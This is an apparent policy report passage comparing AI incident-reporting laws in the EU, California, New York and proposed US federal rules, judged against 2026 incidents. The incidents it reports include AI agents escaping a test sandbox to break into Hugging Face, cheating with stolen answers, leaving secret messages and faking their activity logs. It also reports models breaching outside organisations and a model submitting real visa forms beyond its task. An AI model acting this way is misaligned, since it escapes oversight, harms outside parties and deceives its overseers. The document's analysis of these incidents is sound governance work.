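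Many of these companies already report incidents under other EU laws. If a provider has an equivalent duty under another law, Article 73 requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to medical devices. The Commission's draft would extend this limit to all the AI systems that the Act lists under critical infrastructure, because operators of power, water and transport networks already report disruptions under two EU directives. One of them, the cybersecurity directive NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

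NIS2 requires faster reporting than Article 73, so little is lost if the reports reach the right people. But Article 73 refers to providers that have an equivalent reporting duty, and a software firm that sells a control system to a grid operator may have none. The draft guidance also tells providers to treat some disruptions reported under NIS2 as serious incidents under the AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with the exemption. If the final guidance keeps the exemption as drafted, officials responsible for AI could learn of a power cut caused by AI only if a cybersecurity agency tells them.

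### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Providers of high-risk systems expected to begin reporting on 2 August 2026. But on 27 July, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and postponed most of the rules for these systems. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for products covered by EU safety law.

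Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. Until those rules apply, it is hard to identify anyone who has to report.

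In practice, the Omnibus also delayed incident reporting, though no provision says so outright. The closest is a clause on older systems, under which the Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use or on sale before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to report an incident under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, since their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

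The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the Act where Article 73 does not apply. The Commission's 2025 draft still lists machinery among the products whose providers would have to report, so it is out of date on this point.

Another change is that some reports will go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A company will report there if it builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or if its high-risk system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and those that police forces provide. The AI Office must pass the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

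The maximum fine also depends on who supervises the provider. Member states set their own penalties for failing to report to a national authority. Where the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus allows it to fine a company up to the Act's limit of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching any applicable provision. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that obstructs an investigation.

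### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The National Law Review pointed out that the Omnibus didn't change the timetable for the other EU reporting duty, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. A model is included by default if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, its provider must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

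Article 55 contains no number of days. The definition of a serious incident does not fit well either, because it refers to AI systems, and a model is only one component of a system. The Commission acknowledged the mismatch in its 2025 draft and referred providers of models to its separate guidelines and to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is a voluntary document, published in July 2025, that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists its deadlines:

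- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

For incidents involving infrastructure or deaths, the reporting period begins once the company has a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved. After the first report, the company must send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It can report similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest one.

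The five-day category is the most important addition, because Article 3(49) has no counterpart. A company that follows the Code has to report a serious break-in even if nobody was hurt and nothing was destroyed. A company that rejects the Code must still report serious incidents without undue delay, but it could argue that a break-in that caused none of the listed harms does not qualify. The regular updates are also valuable, because a company's first explanation can be wrong, as OpenAI's was in July.

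The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. In act legal's view, the form should have had a clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The draft form for high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has such a field. It also asks separately when somebody detected the incident and when the company realised that it had to report it. The difference between the two dates would show a regulator how long a problem took to reach the right people inside a company, which took weeks at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

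The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce it until 2 August 2026, after the July attack. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients.

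These requests are legally binding, and the office can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, it can do its own evaluation of the model. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply, so until then the Commission has less power over the older models that many businesses still use.

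### Models that companies have not released

Much of the danger arises before release, when developers test what a new model can do. In ten evaluation runs, the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people, according to an institute report cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

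The EU duty probably does not reach a model that its developer has never released. Article 2 of the Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company that runs a model only on its own computers has not placed it on the market. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing of AI systems in real-world conditions.

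It is unclear whether an incident involves a model on the market when a company tests released and unreleased models side by side, or when the unreleased model is a new version of one it already sells. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the July attack reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, reports that OpenAI did file a report with the Commission but may not have had to.

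A company that expects to release a model soon has good reasons to report an incident anyway, because the AI Office will supervise it after the release. A company that keeps its best model for its own research has less reason to report, and its incidents might be the ones officials most need to know about.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the model has been released. The count includes operations used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

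The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
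4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

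Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has come to harm. Under the reporting section, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, while the section that protects whistleblowers also includes theft that leads to property damage. An employee could therefore be responsible for managing the risk of an event that is a critical safety incident under the whistleblower section but not under the reporting section.

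A frontier developer must report an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill described the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. The final wording is more practical, since a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, but it also allows a company with poor monitoring to comply while reporting very late. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

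A developer's report can be brief. Cal OES asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but reviewing public reports is optional. It can forward reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The statute sets no deadline for reviewing or forwarding reports, whereas a European market surveillance authority must act within seven days. It also gives Cal OES no power to order a company to do anything.

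Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are the only regular information that any of these laws provides about models that a company has not yet released. Their quality depends on the assessments, which each developer carries out under a framework it writes itself. The statute requires the developer to publish and follow this framework, which must explain how it assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk of a model evading oversight.

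The incident reports and the summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be frank and avoids publishing details of unfixed weaknesses that could help attackers, but it also means outsiders will learn little. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. So few companies are above the threshold that it will be difficult to describe an incident in useful detail without revealing which company was involved.

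Employees provide some check on what companies choose to report. The law's whistleblower provisions protect only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and a monthly update on any complaint. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation.

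The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only large frontier developers face this penalty, so the maximum for a single violation is less than 0.2% of any liable company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no civil penalty under the Act for failing to report them.

### How California's law can change

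SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept federal reporting rules in place of its own. The federal rules must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and their purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. They need not require developers to report to California. A developer can use this route by declaring its intent to Cal OES and then following the federal rules. If the developer breaks those rules, it also violates California law. Cal OES must withdraw its approval if the federal rules no longer qualify.

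The clause in SB 53 covers federal guidance as well as legislation. If a federal agency published voluntary reporting standards that were strict enough, California could enforce them against any developer that chose to report under them. This avoids duplicate reporting without leaving a gap if the federal government later weakens its rules, and it is much more carefully designed than the end dates in the COVID-19 rules. The clause does not protect SB 53 from federal preemption, which the statute expressly accepts. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

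From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which seems at least as likely to need changing when models fail in new ways. Cal OES has no power to add a category of incident, so adding one would require a new law.

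### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It differs from California's law mainly in its shorter deadline and its higher penalty for repeat offenders. Large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, according to a December 2025 announcement from Governor Kathy Hochul's office. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish annual reports.

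Illinois's SB 315 uses the same term as California, "critical safety incident", for the events that a frontier developer must report.

A company that operates in all these places will probably plan around the shortest deadline. Once its staff have written a report for New York within 72 hours, they have little reason to hold back California's version for another 12 days. But New York's deadline speeds up reporting elsewhere only if the event meets New York's definition of a reportable incident.

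### Reporting duties in other countries

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, though their citizens use those models and can be harmed when they fail. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules in 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. They counted France and Canada as having no frontier developer because outside estimates put Mistral AI's and Cohere's models below California's threshold. For each jurisdiction, they looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and serious-incident reporting, and recorded both the rules they found and the absences they confirmed.

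Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Eleven covered all four areas at least nominally, and only five had more than one provision in each. The reporting duties mostly came from older regimes on other subjects, so they fell on organisations those regimes already supervised, such as online platforms and regulated firms, and seldom on the company that had built the model. The study is a working paper and its authors are still revising the data, but the pattern is clear enough that small corrections are unlikely to change it.

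A government in this position needs either its own reporting duty or an agreement with a government that has one if it wants to hear about incidents. Schwab and colleagues describe a debate about whether countries can benefit from the EU's rules without writing their own. Some researchers expect the Code of Practice to become a global baseline, because its safety measures apply to the model and building a different model for each market would be expensive. Others reply that a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. The sceptics have the better case on incident reporting, because reports are paperwork and a company can send one to the EU without telling the governments of Kenya or Brazil.

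Even the strongest laws share some gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues (2026), which found that neither law requires companies to report near misses, provides a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report, or allows an incident to be escalated because its harm would be irreversible. The Code's rule on grouping similar incidents does not fill the second gap, since it only lets a company combine reports it already has to make.

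### The four main duties compared

The table uses the Code of Practice's deadlines for general-purpose models, which apply to companies that follow the Code.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Providers, with deployers required to alert them | Providers of models on the EU market | Frontier developers | Large developers |
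| **What** | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Critical safety incidents |
| **To whom** | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Cal OES, or an appropriate authority such as the police if lives are at imminent risk | State of New York |
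| **Deadline** | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| **What follows** | Provider investigates and the authority acts within seven days | Updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | Cal OES reviews the report in confidence and produces a yearly summary from 2027 | Oversight office publishes annual reports |
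| **Maximum penalty** | Set by each member state, or €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office supervises | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Start** | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

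## Setting a reporting threshold, tested on the incidents of 2026

California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, yet state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. OpenAI would not have had to report it under New York's or Illinois's laws either, because all three states define "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). If legislators set a reporting threshold too high, officials learn about dangerous events from the news, but if they set it too low, officials receive more reports than they can read.

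### How the July attack fits SB 53's definition

Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the attack killed and injured nobody. It was also far below the scale of a catastrophic risk. That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, divide it into three elements and find each one doubtful in this case.

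The first is deception. The agents bypassed their restrictions and, as OpenAI understood it in July, tried to pass its test with stolen answers. That could count as deceiving OpenAI, or as using every available means to solve the assigned task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence for deception is stronger now. According to the news site Mission Local, the outside investigators found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. But Cotra thought the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. The statute requires deception "against the frontier developer" and doesn't say whether fooling the developer's software is enough. It probably should count, because a company that runs tens of thousands of agents can only watch most of them through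 software.

The second element is that the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's wording, "designed to elicit this behavior", supports them. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well models could hack inside a closed environment. As far as anyone knows, it was not testing whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Still, two careful readings gave opposite answers, and a company that wants to avoid reporting will prefer the broader reading of the exclusion.

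The third element, that the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. Models that can hack by themselves could do more damage, but the same is true of most improvements in AI, and a limited theft of data is far from mass casualties. However, the statute's list of catastrophic conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The July agents did both, though not at a catastrophic scale. In July, only OpenAI had the details needed to judge whether the attack made a larger one more likely. Cal OES could not have challenged the company's judgement without the report that the company was deciding whether to file.

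A company has to report only if all three elements are present. If its lawyers put the chance of each at 60%, and the three were independent, they would put the chance that the company had to report at about 22%.

The legislature chose this wording late. Amendments added the condition of death or bodily injury to the clauses on loss of control and on model weights, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary from the time. Without that condition, OpenAI would probably have had to report by 4 August, 15 days after it connected its tests to the break-in. Even that would have been arguable, because SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". The narrower list also fits poorly with the law's own findings, which describe timely reporting as a way to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks" (AGORA's copy of the text).

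### Cal OES's answer, and OpenAI's report to the EU

On 10 August, the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committee that the event "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and the outside investigators did not publish their reports until 16 days later, so he could not have taken the faked logs into account.

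A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, because an office that had to read about every ordinary incident, such as a lost password or a fraudulent email, would have less time for the serious ones. But in July the AI company's own models were the attackers. A clause covering only cases in which a model enters someone else's systems without permission would include that attack and exclude nearly all ordinary cybersecurity incidents.

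Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Cal OES has no easy way to find out. A company that decides an event falls below the threshold doesn't have to tell anyone or write down its reasons. Requiring companies to keep a short internal record of each close decision would add little work and give investigators a starting point.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, though as Hennis argued, it may not have had to. European officials therefore received a formal report on an event that the company's home state had no right to be told about. They may not have been able to check much of the report. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation, and in July the Commission could not yet enforce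 them.

Responsibility was also unusually easy to assign in July, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems for assuming that one system causes each incident. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without an explicit agreement. If agents from two companies had attacked Hugging Face together, each company could have argued that the other's agents did the damage. A reporting duty should therefore apply to any company whose model took part.

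### The other incidents of 2026

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes the three cases Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. The breaches went back to April and happened during misconfigured evaluations. In one, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

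In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover that incident or the breaches at Anthropic and Meta.

Another case came to light in October. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department site and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

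The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way to do so. The next day, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during training, but these are voluntary, and Congress has passed no law to back the demand for disclosure. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

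### Three proposals for a wider duty

The most detailed proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, predates the July attack. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9477, with one sponsor, and shows that the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, his office said the country had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with advanced AI.

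The bill would give a developer seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce, counted from when it knows or reasonably believes that something reportable has happened. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), has seven categories:

1. Behaviour that suggests a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown, or get into tools or systems without authorisation.
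2. Theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or signs that a model is trying to copy out its own weights.
3. Capabilities that could seriously assist cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure.
4. Evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.
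5. Capabilities that could help people without the necessary skills to make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
6. Near misses that would have posed a serious risk, where only luck or somebody else's actions prevented one of the events above.
7. Anything else that the Secretary adds by regulation.

None of these requires anyone to have been harmed. The first category exempts some evaluations, but its exception is narrower than California's. It applies only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit the behaviour, the evaluation was the only cause, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production. OpenAI could hardly have been confident in July that it met the last condition. It would also have had trouble showing that a hacking test was the only cause of an attack on a company outside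 the test.

OpenAI posted its own proposal on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the July attack, and the word "could" means that nothing has to be stolen. But it would miss a model that deceives its own developer or sabotages work inside the company, because no other organisation is involved.

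Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure 18 days earlier. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had followed OpenAI's dealings with the original bill, found the company's claim that it had supported SB 53 a little funny, but he welcomed the specific request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps when OpenAI says so. The definition would also suit OpenAI, which had already disclosed the only widely known incident.

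On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered two agencies to recommend how the state could require companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting plan, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and require independent testing, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the plan would cover events like the July attack, and CalMatters reports that it would shorten the reporting deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

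The legislature would have to pass a bill to adopt these recommendations. Members can introduce one from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting". The wording of the new definition will matter more than the number of hours in the deadline, because SB 53 already had a deadline in July that never began to run.

### What each set of rules would have caught

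Four of this year's events show how differently the rules work: the warning OpenAI missed in late May, when staff saw agents getting onto the internet; the July attack; Anthropic's three breaches; and the visa applications.

For the July attack, the table counts from 20 July, when OpenAI's staff connected their tests to the break-in. For Anthropic's breaches, it counts from 30 July, when the company disclosed them publicly. Anthropic must have known somewhat earlier, so its dates in the table are the latest possible. The table treats the federal bill and California's plan as if they had been in force, and assumes that California would still count from discovery. The EU column uses the Code of Practice's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches and assumes that the model falls under the AI Act, which is uncertain for an unreleased model.

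| | California, SB 53 (15 days) | AI Incident Reporting Act (7 days) | California's November plan (48 hours) | EU Code of Practice (5 days) | When governments learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's warning signs, late May** | No | Yes, by early June | Probably, around the end of May | Doubtful | August |
| **Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July** | No, according to Cal OES | Yes, by 27 July | Yes, by 22 July | Probably, by 25 July | The break-in by 16 July, OpenAI's role by 21 July |
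| **Anthropic's three breaches, from April** | No | Yes, by 6 August | Probably, by 1 August | Probably, by 4 August | 30 July at the latest |
| **Visa applications, May and August** | No | Doubtful | Depends on the wording | No | October at the latest |

A wider law would not have sped up OpenAI's disclosure about the July attack, because the company went public the day after it made the connection, sooner than any of these deadlines required. But the law would have made that disclosure compulsory and given officials a right to details.

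The May incident is the one in the table where a wider law could have made a difference. Under the federal bill, the Secretary of Commerce could have had a report in early June, more than a month before the attack. That is far from certain, because the bill's seven-day period starts when the "developer" knows or reasonably believes that something reportable has occurred, and in May the team that knew never got its warning to the people in charge. A drafter could resolve this ambiguity by stating that the period begins when any employee responsible for testing, security or safety becomes aware of the event.

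Anthropic's breaches show a different weakness in the deadlines in the table, all of which start only when a company discovers the incident. The breaches had gone unnoticed since April, so changing 15 days to 48 hours would have shortened a delay of about three months by at most 13 days.

The visa applications are a hard case for a reporting threshold. The forms were on a public website, so the model probably didn't gain unauthorised access to anything, and nobody was harmed. Yet the model acted on a real government system because its practice copy was broken, and the same behaviour could be serious if the form moved money or ordered chemicals. A report like that belongs in a collection of near misses that researchers can study, but it doesn't need an official to respond within two days.

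### Harm or event as the trigger

A threshold based on harm keeps the number of reports small and is fairly easy to apply, because a company can usually tell whether somebody died and nobody has to argue about what a model intended. But the authorities will often hear about a death anyway. Arnold and Llerena conclude that a law limited to disasters gives the government little new information. They would ask instead what information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure.

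That principle is good for choosing what goes on the list, but it would make a poor legal test because a company would have to guess what officials already understand. The federal bill turns the principle into categories, some of them very broad. METR, one of the two organisations that investigated the July attack, had reported a few months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. A developer that runs thousands of agents may see behaviour that fits the bill's first category every day. The third category covers capabilities, so a company might have to report a model that is good at hacking even if it has never done anything wrong.

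Too many reports would be a problem for officials as well as companies. A small office that receives hundreds a week will start to skim them, and a company could hide a serious incident among them by describing it blandly. The threshold should separate events that need a quick report from those that can wait. A quick report could be compulsory when a model enters another organisation's systems without permission, when a model keeps running outside its test environment after staff have tried to stop it, or when somebody steals model weights. A company can check on the day whether any of these has happened. Attempts that its safeguards stopped could go into a monthly or quarterly summary, with numbers and a few examples.

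Arnold and Llerena argue that because the state laws require only a brief report, legislators can apply them to many kinds of event and keep the narrow definitions for duties that take more work.

### Near misses, and what aviation does with them

The aviation industry learned the value of reporting near misses after a crash. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

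The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976, gives pilots, controllers and others a place to send such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. People have sent in more than two million reports.

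Three features of the aviation system would carry over to AI: the body that collects reports has no power to punish, people get something in return for reporting, and everyone in the industry can read the lessons. Anonymity would be much harder, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas thousands of pilots fly the same routes. The FAA also knew at least roughly which dangers it was looking for, and AI companies often don't. A collection of near-miss reports would still have been useful this spring. Anthropic's models were breaching outside organisations from April, and OpenAI's staff saw their own agents escaping in May, but neither company had a routine way to warn the other.

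The federal bill requires developers to report a near miss only if harm was "reasonably likely" and the only reason it didn't happen was unrelated to the developer's safeguards. This test covers the cases where only luck prevented harm, which matter most because the developer may not be lucky next time. But the developer would have to judge what would have happened in other circumstances, and it has an interest in concluding that its safeguards worked. The test also excludes cases where three safeguards failed and a fourth worked, even though engineers elsewhere would want to know about the three failures. It would be better to have a voluntary, confidential channel for most near misses and a short list of the worst kinds that developers must report.

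The channel would also need a stable host. FAS, a science policy organisation, has proposed a federal hub, with a statutory basis, for AI incident reports. It points out that existing public databases depend on the continued support of the organisations that run them.

### Unreleased models and the incentive not to look

All of the incidents in the table happened during testing, before or apart from ordinary customer use. SB 53 already covers unreleased models on paper, but its findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment. It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers a model still in training, because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

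Companies will usually be the first and most skilled users of their own models. Arnold and Llerena expect the models companies run internally to be more capable than the ones they sell, and sometimes to have fewer safeguards, as in a test of how well a model can hack. They think the gap could grow as companies use AI for their own research. The main argument against reporting on internal work is that tests are meant to make models fail, and researchers might design gentler ones if every failure led to a government report. The threshold therefore needs an exception for behaviour that a test set out to provoke, but the exception should end when the model affects anything outside the test environment.

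A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that never checks its logs never has to report. One that searches its records, as Anthropic did in July, may find several old incidents and have to explain why it missed them. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem with risk assessments. If a company must report what its assessments find, but no law sets a minimum standard for them, it has a reason to do fewer or do them badly.

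To reduce this incentive, the law could require a minimum level of monitoring, as OpenAI suggested in August. It could also start the deadline when a company should have known about an event, although lawyers would then argue about what good monitoring would have found. Or it could exempt a company from fines for late reporting if it finds an old incident in its own search and reports it promptly. The monitoring duty matters most because only it would have given Anthropic a firm reason to look in April. Frontier developers can afford to keep logs and pay people to read them.

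Smaller developers are a harder problem. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider a demonstration in June more worrying than the escapes from testing. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models that anyone can download could power a computer worm, a program that spreads from one device to another, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. No frontier developer could report such a worm, since the person running it may never contact the company that made the model. Matias and Zhang argue for incident reporting that is independent of frontier developers. California's portal for the public could serve this purpose if Cal OES had to read what people send.

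### First notice and full report

A shorter deadline gets help to victims sooner and lets officials warn other companies that may have the same weakness. But it also takes time from the people trying to stop the incident, and their early account may be wrong, as OpenAI's was.

The usual solution is a short notice followed by a full report. Arnold and Llerena would require only the notice at first if fast reporting would interfere with containment, with details to follow afterwards or when officials ask for them. They think many events, including ones like the July attack, could have a more relaxed timetable. That timetable is right for the full analysis, but a notice of a few lines within 48 hours is a small burden and would help a victim that, like Hugging Face, doesn't know whose model attacked it.

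SB 53 allows a developer to amend its report but doesn't require it, so the first version can remain the only one. The federal bill would require supplements as new facts emerge. Neither text is very specific about what a full report should contain. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the public could not answer in July, many of which would suit a standard form:

- How hard was it to escape from the test environment?
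- What instructions and incentives did the models have?
- How did their safeguards differ from those on models that customers use?
- How long did the company take to detect the problem, stop it and tell the people affected?
- Had it seen anything similar before?
- When will it restart the tests, and what will it change first?

The question about earlier incidents is particularly useful. An honest answer from OpenAI in July would have led straight to the warnings in May.

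### Confidentiality and protection for those who report

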